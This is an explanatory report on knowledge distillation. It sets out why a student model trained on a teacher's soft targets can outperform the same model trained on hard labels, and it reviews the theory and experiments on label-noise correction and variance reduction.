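# Why a student model can learn more from a teacher's soft targets than from the original hard labels

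## What does it mean to train on a teacher's outputs, and what needs explaining?

Knowledge distillation trains a new machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The teacher may be a single network or a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, and the student is usually smaller. Engineers mostly use distillation to cut costs. They train a small model to imitate a large one that has learned a task well, then run the small model on a phone or use it to answer requests. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method began as a way to compress neural networks and has since spread through computer vision, language processing and large language models.

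In 2014, Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* drew attention to student networks that were more accurate than networks of the same size trained directly on the dataset's labels, even though the teacher had learned from the same labels. A small model's ability to copy a large one is useful and not very mysterious. The students' higher accuracy is odder, and explaining exactly why takes a few definitions.

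### Labels, logits and the distillation loss

In classification, a model receives an input x, such as a photograph, and chooses one of K classes. Each training example has an original label, which is the class the dataset gives it and may be wrong. For training, the label is written as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Any target of this form is a hard label, whether the class came from the dataset or from a model. A label that a model supplies is a pseudo-label, and it is hard if it records only the class the model chose.

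A neural network classifier first computes one raw score per class, z₁ to z_K. These scores are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. A soft target spreads probability over several classes. In distillation, the soft target is the teacher's predicted distribution.

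Given a photograph of a cat and three possible classes, a teacher might output logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck.

| Target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft target, T = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Soft target, T = 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

Cat has the highest value in all three rows, but only the soft targets also show that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in their slides *Dark knowledge*, coined that term for whatever the relative probabilities of the wrong classes reveal.

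Training usually measures how far the student's distribution q is from the target p with cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k. With a hard label, every term but one is zero, leaving −log q for the labelled class. Suppose one student gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, while another gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Both have a loss of 0.357 against the hard label, because that loss doesn't depend on how a student divides the remaining 0.3. The first student's loss against the soft target at T = 1 is 0.510 and the second's is 0.591, so training pushes the second student to move probability from truck to dog.

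Many papers write the teacher term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p. The entropy of p depends only on the teacher, so training the student to minimize the KL divergence is equivalent to training it to minimize the cross-entropy.

The standard distillation loss mixes a teacher term with an original-label term:

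$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}\right) + \alpha\,H\!\left(y,\,p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

Here y is the original label, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the label term and the teacher term. The student trains only on the labels at α = 1 and only on the teacher's outputs at α = 0. The teacher term uses the same raised temperature T for both models, and the label term uses T = 1. This two-part loss, with its factor of T², comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the label term. The gradient of the soft cross-entropy with respect to a student logit is (q_k − p_k)/T, and at high temperatures q_k − p_k also shrinks roughly as 1/T, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². Without the factor of T², changing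 the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

The true class probabilities, P(y|x), also called Bayes class probabilities, are the chances of each class given the input. If a photograph is so blurred that 70% of the scenes that could have produced it contain a cat and 30% a dog, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The original label is a single draw from that distribution, so the label "dog" may be correct for this picture and still be a poor summary of what the pixels show. Nobody knows P(y|x) in practice, but *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes a common view that the teacher's output is an estimate of it. On this view, a more accurate teacher is not necessarily a better estimator.

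A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted classes occur. Among all the pictures to which a calibrated model assigns a 0.8 probability of "cat", about 80% are cats. Calibration is a weaker property than outputting P(y|x) for each input. A model that ignored its input and always output the overall frequency of each class would be calibrated, but it would be useless as a teacher.

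### How can a copy teach more than the original?

The teacher's outputs depend only on its training data, its design, and random numbers such as its initial weights. A network trained on the original labels uses the same data, so it isn't obvious what the teacher's processed version of those labels could add.

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. They called the gains a mystery because the procedure receives no new information about the task. *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (2026), a paper on models that map surface water, states this idea as a proposition. Given the teacher and the inputs, any training signal computed deterministically from them, including soft outputs, contains no further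 information about the unknown true labels. The paper allows that such a signal may still change the path of optimization or the student's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

That proposition takes the teacher as given, but a network trained on the original labels has no teacher. The argument can be extended to cover the teacher's own training. If that training used only the shared dataset and a random seed, the teacher's outputs cannot contain any information about the task that was not already in the dataset.

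Soft targets can make the information in the training data easier to use. Similarly, a number's prime factors hold no information beyond the number itself, but they help in simplifying a fraction. A network of fixed size that trains by gradient descent for a limited time does not extract everything its labels contain, and it may extract more when the same information is presented differently. Ba and Caruana concluded in a footnote that, since shallow networks reached high accuracy without any new data, better learning algorithms ought to be able to train them to that accuracy from the original labels alone.

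A teacher can also pass on things that didn't come from the labels. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image. A student without convolutions lacks that assumption, but it learns some of the consequences by imitating the teacher. It can also learn some of the effects of tricks used in the teacher's training, such as shifting each image by a pixel or two. In these cases, it is true but somewhat misleading to say that the teacher learned from the same labels.

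Sometimes a student learns more from a teacher's outputs simply because the teacher was trained on more labels. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of students with identical architectures and settings, one on the teacher's outputs (distillation) and one on the original labels, and varied how much of the teacher's data each pair received. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, students with a tenth of the data reached 35.4% accuracy from the labels, and distillation added 25.5 points. With all of the data they reached 74.4%, and distillation added 2.1 points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the full-data gain was 1.5 points. The 25.5-point gain is easy to understand because the teacher could pass on what it had learned from the other nine tenths of the data, but the gains with full data need another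 explanation.

### Three comparisons that get mixed up

"Distillation helps" can mean that the student beats the same model trained on the original labels, that the student beats its teacher, or that soft targets work better than hard labels assigned by the same teacher. Each claim needs a different control, and evidence for one may not bear on another. This report is mainly about the first claim.

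More strikingly, a student can outperform its teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teachers, and the students did better on both image and language tasks. Such gains are not limited to weak teachers. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) notes that the teachers in earlier papers almost always fell short of the best known accuracies. It reports that self-distillation still improved on stronger teachers, including a ResNet18 (a standard image network) with 95.56% test accuracy.

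The confusion comes from self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model as the student but trained on the original labels. A student that beats this teacher has, more or less by definition, also beaten the same model trained on those labels. When the teacher is larger, a student can do much better than the same model trained on the original labels and still fall well short of the teacher, which is the usual case in practice.

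Comparing soft targets with the teacher's own hard labels isolates the value of the spread-out probabilities. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced a variant of distillation that keeps only the teacher's top class and treats it as the true label. *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) tried both versions on ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, and got 75.7% accuracy with soft targets and 75.4% with hard ones. If this small gap were typical, most of what a student gains from a teacher would have to come from which class the teacher picks, and little from how it spreads probability over the other classes.

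Even that inference needs some care, because a teacher can give the same picture different hard labels. Training pipelines crop and distort images at random, and the teacher may name a different class for a different crop. A photograph of a dog beside a car has a single original label, but over many training passes the teacher can label some crops "dog" and others "car". The teacher's hard labels can therefore carry some of the information one would expect only from soft targets.

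### The first results

Ba and Caruana wanted to know whether a network with a single hidden layer can compute what a deep network computes. In 2006, Caruana and others had shown that a small network trained to imitate a group of models with a thousand times as many parameters could often match the group. Ba and Caruana applied the same method to shallow networks, and a by-product of their experiments was a comparison with training on the original labels.

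Ba and Caruana's cleaner experiment used TIMIT, a corpus of recorded speech. The input was a short stretch of audio, and the target was one of 183 classes, three states for each of 61 speech sounds, or phones. The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, whose averaged outputs gave a phone error rate of 18.5% on the test set. Ba and Caruana had no further recordings from the same source, so they discarded the labels on the 1.1 million training frames, relabeled the frames with the teacher's averaged logits, and trained the students to match those logits.

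A shallow network with about 8,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels and 21.6% when trained on the teacher's outputs. With 400,000 hidden units, the error rate was 23.6% with the labels and 20.0% with the teacher's outputs, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network. Having fifty times as many hidden units therefore helped only when the network was trained on the teacher's outputs. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the shallow networks' poor results, that they were too small to represent a good solution.

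The 400,000-unit pair deserves more weight than the 8,000-unit pair. Its two networks share one architecture, whereas the smaller student had an extra linear layer that its label-trained counterpart lacked. That layer speeds up training, though it adds nothing to what the network can represent. The larger pair's drop of 3.6 points is also easier to trust than the smaller pair's 1.5, because the test set has only 24 speakers and the paper reports one error rate per network, with no spread over repeated runs.

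The second experiment, on CIFAR-10, shows a larger gain but is weaker evidence. A network with one convolutional layer had an error rate of 21.8% after training on the original labels. A student of the same design had an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for its teacher, an ensemble of four networks. But the student also trained on about a million images beyond the 50,000 in the training set, all labelled by the teacher, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the teacher's targets and how much from the extra images.

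*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up that Caruana co-wrote, removed that confound. The students trained only on distorted copies of the CIFAR-10 training images, and an automatic search tuned both the students and the networks trained on labels. The teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks, reached 93.8% accuracy. At 10 million parameters, a network with one convolutional layer rose from 84.6% on the original labels to 87.3% as a student. With four convolutional layers, the gain was only 0.8 points. Students therefore still did better without the extra images, but the gain was much smaller than before. Urban and colleagues wrote that the reason for the gain was "not yet well understood".

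The best-known figures come from Hinton and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 test errors when it was trained on the original labels alone. When it was also trained to match the soft targets of a larger teacher network at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The teacher made 67.

Halving the error count is a large improvement, but the comparison favored the student. The network with 146 errors was trained without regularization, so nothing discouraged it from memorizing the examples, and some of the improvement might have been possible without a teacher. The teacher was trained with strong regularization and on digits shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, while the student saw no shifted digits. Hinton and colleagues took the student's success as a sign that soft targets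 can transfer what the teacher learned from the shifts, but this also means that the soft targets contained more than a reworking of the labels. The student also did not learn from soft targets alone, because its loss included the original labels.

Their speech experiment is less famous but better controlled. They trained ten networks with the same architecture on the same roughly 2,000 hours of spoken English, each from different starting weights. A single network, the baseline, classified 58.9% of the test frames correctly, and the averaged predictions of all ten were correct for 61.1%. A student trained on both the ensemble's soft targets and the original labels reached 60.8%. It had the same architecture and training data as the baseline, and the data contained about 700 million examples, so a shortage of labels is not an obvious explanation for the student's higher accuracy.

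### Four possible reasons

Ba and Caruana gave the puzzle a short discussion, with four reasons why a teacher's targets might serve a student better than the original labels:

- Some of the original labels may be wrong. The teacher may eliminate some of these errors, which makes learning easier for the student.
- The relation between inputs and class probabilities, p(y|X), may have complex regions that are hard to learn from the available features and the density of examples. The teacher may replace them with simpler, soft labels.
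- Hard 0/1 labels may be harder to learn from than a teacher's conditional probabilities. On TIMIT a hard label has one non-zero entry out of 183, while the teacher gives non-zero targets for most classes and can spread its uncertainty over several of them in difficult cases. That uncertainty tells the student more than the original label does, and training on logits enhances the benefit.
- The original labels may depend partly on features that the model does not receive as inputs. The teacher's targets are a function of the available inputs only, so the dependence on the missing features is gone.

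The last of these reasons is the least intuitive. For example, a radiologist might label scans with the patient's file open, while the model receives only the scans. Two nearly identical scans may then have opposite labels because of something in the files. Training a student on those labels pushes it to separate the two scans even though nothing in the images explains the difference, whereas a good teacher gives both about the same intermediate probability. Without the file, its influence on the labels looks like chance, so this reason overlaps heavily with the one about uncertainty.

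Ba and Caruana offered all four reasons as possibilities and ran no experiment to separate them. They did show that students improve as their teachers become more accurate, but that would be expected under any of the four. Under other conditions, the reasons lead to different predictions. Removing label errors cannot help if the labels contain none. If the gain comes from the teacher's uncertainty, keeping only the teacher's top class should remove most of it. If it comes from simplification, the weakest students should gain the most. The results of Urban and colleagues fit that last prediction, with gains of 2.7 points for students with one convolutional layer and 0.8 for those with four, although the shallowest networks also had the most room to improve and differed most from the teacher in design.

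After the list, Ba and Caruana remarked that all of these mechanisms can be seen as forms of regularization, which help keep the student from overfitting. This suggests a rival account in which regularization is all that a teacher provides. If so, a simpler method might provide it too, such as label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution and needs no teacher. Another rival account is that the teacher speeds up training. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) write that many hypotheses still compete, and they divide the field into those who credit distillation with better performance on new data and those who credit it with easier optimization. They favour the optimization account because, in the models they analyse, the student reaches the same solution as an identical model trained on the hard labels, but sooner.

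## Does the teacher remove errors from the labels?

Ba and Caruana's first suggestion was that a teacher corrects some of the errors in the original labels. This is the easiest of their four reasons to test, because researchers can corrupt labels on purpose and count how many the teacher corrects. It is less obvious why a teacher would correct any of them, since it was trained on the wrong labels too and reproducing them lowered its loss.

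A large enough network, trained for long enough, can reproduce every label in its training set. Its outputs on those images then match the original labels, including the mistakes, so a student that imitates them gains nothing. A teacher can correct mistakes only if it doesn't memorize every label, whether because it is too small, because training ends early, or because regularization penalizes large weights. Such a teacher has to give similar images similar predictions, so each prediction is partly an average over the labels of similar examples. If most of those labels are right, they outweigh an isolated wrong one.

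### Ten photographs of a cat

Suppose a dataset contains ten nearly identical photographs of a cat, and the people who labeled them called three of them dogs. Write 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so that the average label is 0.7. Suppose also that the teacher's output for each photograph mixes that photograph's own label with the group average:

$$\text{output} = a \times \text{own label} + (1-a)\times 0.7$$

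The number a measures how much the teacher memorizes. At a = 1 the teacher repeats every label, and at a = 0 it outputs 0.7 for all ten photographs. Any output above 0.5 counts as "cat".

With a = 0.2, the teacher gives a mislabeled photograph 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it classifies all ten correctly. With a = 0.5, it gives the mislabeled photograph only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and still classifies it as a dog. But a student trained on the teacher's outputs has a target of 0.35 for that photograph instead of 0. A student with the same architecture averages these outputs the way the teacher averaged the labels. The outputs still average 0.7, so the student gives the mislabeled photograph 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.525 and classifies it correctly.

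| a = 0.5 | Mislabeled photograph | Correctly labeled photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Student | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| Student's student | 0.613 | 0.738 |

Every round of training multiplies the weight of the original label by a, with the teacher counted as the first round. After k rounds, the probability of the mislabeled photograph's correct class is 0.7 × (1 − aᵏ), which is above 0.5 once aᵏ is below 2/7 (about 0.286). This takes two rounds (the teacher and one student) at a = 0.5 and twelve rounds at a = 0.9, and it never happens at a = 1. The correction also makes the outputs for the correctly labeled photographs less confident each round.

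At a = 0.2, rounding the teacher's outputs to 0 or 1 produces ten correct hard pseudo-labels. At a = 0.5, rounding turns 0.35 back into 0 and restores the original mistakes. A soft target can therefore keep a partial correction that a hard one loses, and this advantage does not depend on how much cats resemble dogs.

### When the student is right and the teacher is wrong

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, proved a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. They assume two equally common classes, with a randomly chosen fraction p of the labels in each class wrong, where p is below one half. A fixed feature extractor turns each image into a vector of length 1. Any two training images from the same class are equally similar, with an inner product c between 0 and 1, while images from different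 classes have no similarity because their vectors are orthogonal. The proof also assumes that the teacher and student have the same penalty on squared weights, that the student trains only on the teacher's soft outputs, and that the number of images grows without limit.

What happens depends on the corruption rate. When few labels are wrong, the teacher already classifies everything correctly and the student has nothing to add. When nearly half are wrong, teacher and student both repeat every mistake. In a band between these, the student reaches 100% accuracy while the teacher reaches only 100(1 − p)%, because it gets exactly the mislabeled images wrong. Das and Sanghavi located the band in terms of a quantity r = (1 − c)/(8nλ), where n is the number of images per class and λ the strength of the penalty. For r between 0.10 and 0.54, the theorem covers

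$$\max\left(\frac{1.08-r}{2.08},\ \frac{1+r}{3.7}\right) < p < 1-\frac{0.51\,(1+r)^2}{1+2r}$$

At r = 0.3, this band runs from 37.5% to 46.1%. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the teacher classifies 60% of the images correctly and the student classifies all of them correctly. Das and Sanghavi confirmed that the true band is wider by solving the equations on a computer. The proof misses part of the band because it replaces the curved sigmoid function with a straight line and bounds the error.

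The equal inner products are an idealization, which Das and Sanghavi defend as a stand-in for an average over a large dataset. The meaning of "accuracy" in the theorem needs more caution, because with unlimited data they treat accuracy on the training images as accuracy on the whole population. The result therefore applies to images whose own wrong labels the teacher was trained on. The teacher would presumably classify an eleventh photograph of the cat correctly without help, because it was never trained on a wrong label for that photograph. On ordinary test images, the benefit has to be less direct. A wrong label that the teacher has partly fitted also disturbs its predictions for new images that look like the mislabeled one.

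Das and Sanghavi's experiments suggest that it does occur. They took a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on other image datasets whose labels they had randomly corrupted. They trained the students only on the teacher's outputs. The table gives the student's test accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects in 257 classes, and Food-101 contains pictures of dishes in 101 classes.

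| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

The gain from self-distillation grows with the corruption rate on all three datasets and disappears at 0%. The labels in the 0% row still contain each dataset's original errors, but these were evidently too few, or of the wrong kind, for self-distillation to improve the student.

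Real labeling mistakes are rarely random. People confuse a shark with a ray more often than with a hamster, and such mistakes should be harder for correct labels to outweigh because they are concentrated in a few wrong classes. When Das and Sanghavi swapped half the CIFAR-100 labels only within groups of similar classes, the student's gain was 4.19 points, double the gain with random swaps. On Caltech-256, limiting the swaps to the classes the model found hardest to tell apart reduced the gain from 8.54 to 5.77 points. There seems to be no simple rule for which errors lead to the largest gain.

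Students often did best when the original labels had a *negative* weight in the loss. On Caltech-256 with half the labels wrong, giving the teacher's outputs a weight of 1.5 and the labels a weight of −0.5 raised the gain from 8.54 points to 10.04. With a different frozen network, VGG-16, the best weights were 3.5 and −2.5, and the gain rose from 2.01 to 5.86. The example of the ten photographs shows why a negative weight can help. At a = 0.5, the teacher's outputs still contain half of each original label. Doubling the output and subtracting the label removes the label's contribution and leaves only the group average, which is 2 × 0.35 − 0 = 0.7 for a mislabeled photograph and 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 for a correctly labeled one.

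### More classes, more rounds

The rule for the ten photographs is a special case of a formula that Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derived for any number of classes. They also trained a single layer on fixed features, and assumed that two images from the same class resemble each other by a fixed amount and two images from different classes by a smaller fixed amount. To get a solution in closed form, they replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, which is accurate when the logits are small. The output for a training image after k rounds is then

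$$a^k\,(\text{own label}) + (b^k-a^k)\,(\text{average label of its true class}) + (1-b^k)\,(\text{uniform distribution})$$

where a and b lie between 0 and 1, a is the smaller, and both depend on the features, the size of the dataset and the strength of regularization. Setting b = 1 gives back the cat photographs. The true class appears in the formula even though the model never sees the true labels, because the features alone group the images correctly. That is a lot to assume. If the features put some huskies among the wolves, averaging would spread the wrong label instead of removing it.

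Jeong and Chung showed that the model classifies everything correctly if, in each true class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of any single wrong label by more than 1/((b/a)ᵏ − 1). With b = 1 and shares of 0.7 and 0.3, this again gives aᵏ below 2/7. The required margin shrinks toward zero with more rounds, so eventually the correct label only has to be the most common one, even if it isn't a majority. With a hundred classes, 90% of the labels could be wrong and averaging could still recover the truth, provided the wrong labels were spread across the other classes.

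Repetition has a drawback that the example of the ten photographs doesn't show. When b is below 1, bᵏ also shrinks as k grows, and every output moves toward the uniform distribution. In the formula, the true class still has the highest probability, but its margin keeps shrinking, and a real model trained on finite data will eventually fail to rank it first.

One of their proposals avoids the extra rounds. It uses a method from partial label learning, in which the student's target gives probability ½ to each of the teacher's top two classes and zero to the rest. For a mislabeled image, those two are usually the true class and the class on the label. For a correctly labeled image, they are the true class and the class most often confused with it. The true class is in every pair while the wrong ones vary, so a single student can pick it out wherever the correct label is more common than any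 wrong one. The errors must be spread over several classes, because with only two classes every image would get the same pair.

Jeong and Chung also tested very high corruption rates on CIFAR-100, again with a frozen network. With 70% of the labels wrong, the teacher's test accuracy was 51.2% and the first student's was 52.9%, and two more rounds brought no further change. With 85% wrong, the teacher reached 35.3%, the first student 38.3%, the third student 38.4%, and the student with top-two targets 42.2%. Nearly all of the benefit of ordinary self-distillation came in the first round. They chose the regularization strength so that b/a would be close to 2, where their theory predicts a visible effect, so an arbitrary setup may not produce similar gains.

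The most informative result comes from a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment in which each class had one wrong label that was twice as common as each of the others. At a corruption rate of 85%, 15% of a class's images kept the correct label and 17% got the most common wrong one. The outvoting account predicts that averaging will lower accuracy in this case, and accuracy did fall, from 24.4% for the teacher to 22.0% for the first student.

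In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) worked out how much repetition could gain in linear regression if every round were set up perfectly. In their setting, the label is a number, and random noise shifts every label a little from its true value. Their baseline was ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Das and Sanghavi had already shown that relying more on the teacher in this setting lowers the variance of the fitted weights (how much they would change if the noise were different) and increases their bias (a consistent pull away from the true values).

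Pareek and colleagues constructed regression problems with n examples, noise of variance γ², and inputs that vary in r independent directions. They measured excess risk, the expected squared error in the predictions beyond the noise itself. On these problems, ridge regression has an excess risk of at least 0.98rγ²/n even with the best tuning, while r rounds of self-distillation can reduce it to γ²/n. With 100 directions, that is nearly a hundredfold improvement. The proven advantage over a single round is much weaker. The lower bound for one round is about 0.0019rγ²/n, so r rounds are guaranteed to do better than one only when r is above roughly 500.

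In these problems, the quantity to predict depends on just one of the r directions, while noise affects all of them. Ridge regression has a single setting, which shrinks every direction according to a fixed formula, so it cannot suppress the useless directions without also weakening the useful one. Each round of self-distillation adds another setting, the balance between the teacher's predictions and the labels, and r settings are enough to treat r directions separately. But Pareek and colleagues proved that no number of rounds beats well-tuned ridge regression if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the quantity to predict depends equally on all of them.

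They also tried two rounds of self-distillation on public datasets. On an air-quality dataset, the test error was 2.01 with ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a 47.2% drop from ridge regression. On a dataset of household appliance energy use, self-distillation gave no improvement. The air-quality result fits poorly with the idea that the teacher cleans the labels, because the weights on the teacher's predictions were −0.9 in the first round and −16.2 in the second, so each student's targets pointed away from the previous model's predictions. The theorem and the air-quality result are good evidence that repeated fitting can reduce the damage from noise, but poor evidence that imitating the teacher is what reduces it.

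### Do corrections need soft targets?

If a teacher helps by correcting wrong labels, the student should need only the teacher's predicted classes, not its probabilities. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear classifier for two separable classes can improve by retraining on its own hard predictions. The proof applies when close to half of the given labels are wrong and the number of examples falls within a certain range. The benefit grows with the gap between the classes, because a mislabeled point far from the boundary is easy to correct. In simulations with the same number of wrong labels, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the gap was wide and had no effect when it was narrow.

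Their experiments went beyond linear models to whole networks trained from scratch. The wrong labels came from a privacy technique that randomizes labels to hide each individual's true label. In one CIFAR-10 run, 57.1% of the given labels were correct. A ResNet-18 trained on them predicted the correct class for 81.6% of the same training images, and retraining on those predictions raised test accuracy from 79.1% to 81.3%.

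The same experiments show the effect of memorization. On CIFAR-100 with 46% of the labels correct, the ResNet-18 scored 44.5% and retraining added 2.5 points. A larger ResNet-34 scored only 37.5%, and retraining added 1.8 points. Das and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the larger network's overfitting to the wrong labels. In terms of the photographs, the larger network had a higher value of a and passed on more of the mistakes.

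In one of their results, retraining on the network's predictions raised test accuracy even though the predictions contained slightly more errors than the given labels. At the lowest noise level on CIFAR-100, 68.1% of the given labels and 66.5% of the predicted ones were correct, but retraining raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. The type of error might explain the gain. The privacy technique assigns wrong labels at random, whereas a network tends to make the same mistake on similar images, and consistent mistakes may be easier for a student to fit.

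None of this compares hard targets with soft ones directly. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) does, in a setting simple enough to calculate the answer. The data are two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points, one per class, so no classifier can be perfect. Each training label is flipped with a fixed probability. The teacher and student are linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, and the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. As the temperature approaches zero, those outputs become hard pseudo-labels.

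Self-distillation has more settings than ordinary training, so it can look good just because someone tuned it more. To avoid this, Takanami and colleagues found the best possible settings for every method, including the single-model baseline. They could do so because they had formulas for the test error of very large problems. The formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical proof, but simulations agreed with them closely.

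In the first test the labels had no errors, so any gain had to come from something other than correcting flipped labels. For linear classifiers trained with squared error, the best self-distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the dataset and the spread of the clouds. With flipped labels the gains were much larger, especially when there were many flips and plenty of data. In those conditions, hard pseudo-labels did nearly as well as soft targets. Soft targets had a clear relative advantage when data were scarce or there were few errors, but the total gain was small in those cases.

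With 40% of the labels flipped, the benefit of repeated rounds also depended on the amount of data. Given ten or more examples per input dimension, three rounds brought the error almost down to that of a model trained on clean labels. With fewer than one example for every five dimensions, even ten rounds barely helped. The largest gains came in between, where the teacher had enough data to correct labels and the original model still had room to improve. But in a version with very strong regularization and too little data for the spread of the clouds, repeating the rounds indefinitely reduced the classifier to guessing. When the classes were unequal in size, repeated rounds pushed the boundary to one side until the model put most points in a single class. Keeping the boundary's offset fixed after the first model largely prevented this.

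Takanami and colleagues then checked these predictions on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, training a final layer on features from a frozen ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. With 40% of the labels flipped and a moderate amount of data, self-distillation on the ResNet-18 features improved performance by about 5%, and hard pseudo-labels produced a substantial part of that gain. Soft targets mattered more when there was less data, as the calculations had predicted. The gain vanished when there was a large amount of data or when no labels were flipped.

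They tuned the settings on the test images, so the error rates are probably too low. That is less of a problem for the comparison between hard and soft targets. Hard pseudo-labels are one end of the temperature range, so a search over all temperatures can only match or beat them. The search therefore favored soft targets, yet they won by only a small margin. The best teachers also gave more extreme probabilities than the best stand-alone models did, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to flatten the probabilities.

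Hardening the teacher's soft targets keeps only its top class for each image and discards its confidence, so training a student on these hard pseudo-labels can show how much of the gain comes from removing label errors. A hard pseudo-label differs from the original label only on images where the teacher disagrees with that label, so any advantage over the original labels must come from those disagreements. When 40% of the labels are wrong and the teacher is reasonably good, most of the disagreements are corrections. If hard pseudo-labels then produce most of the gain that soft targets do, most of the gain came from corrected labels.

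The reverse argument is weaker, because a student that does better with soft targets than with hard ones may still be benefiting from error removal. For example, the teacher's output of 0.35 for the photograph partly corrects the label, and rounding it to 0 removes that correction. The remaining gap between soft and hard targets is therefore an upper limit on what dark knowledge contributes in these experiments.

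It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary distillation. Dark knowledge in Hinton's sense is information about how the wrong classes compare, for example that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. Takanami and colleagues' test could not have detected such information, because their task has only one wrong class. They use the term for anything a soft output contains beyond the chosen class, which in their setting can only be confidence.

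Das and Sanghavi's uncorrupted datasets partly fill that gap. They had between 100 and 257 classes and the students saw full soft targets, yet no student beat its teacher. But those students, like Takanami and colleagues', trained only a linear layer on features from a pretrained network. Their teachers also had the same architecture, so the students could not benefit from anything a bigger model might have learned. Takanami and colleagues acknowledge that soft outputs may matter more in deep networks, which learn their own features. Furlanello and colleagues' students, which did beat their teachers, were such networks, trained on image datasets that had not been deliberately corrupted.

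## Why would a teacher's probabilities help when no label is wrong?

A label can be correct and still mislead a student. The blurred photograph from earlier has true class probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so a label drawn from them will be "dog" three times in ten. That label pushes the student toward classifying all such photographs as dogs. A target of 0.7 and 0.3 avoids this because it doesn't depend on which label was drawn. This could explain how distillation raises accuracy on datasets that nobody has corrupted, where a teacher has few errors to remove.

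*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) made the idea precise by comparing the training loss computed with drawn labels to the same loss computed with the true class probabilities.

### The same average with less noise

Let ℓ(y, x) be the loss of a student with fixed weights on input x when the label is y. The ordinary training loss averages ℓ(y, x) over N examples, using the label that was randomly drawn for each one. The alternative replaces each example's loss with the average of ℓ over all classes, weighted by P(y|x). Both losses have the same expected value, because the expected loss for a randomly drawn label is this weighted average.

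Their variances differ. By the law of total variance, the variance of the loss on one random example is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(y,x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell(y,x)\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,x)\mid x]\big)$$

The left-hand term of the sum comes from the random label, and the right-hand term from the random choice of input. True class probabilities remove the label term and leave the input term as it was. Averaging over N independent examples divides every variance by N, so the loss with drawn labels has the larger variance by

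$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell(y,x)\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a student gives the blurred photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Its loss is 0.223 if the label is "cat" and 1.609 if it is "dog". The expected loss is 0.639 with a standard deviation of 0.635, so the noise is about as large as the expected loss. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is 0.639 every time.

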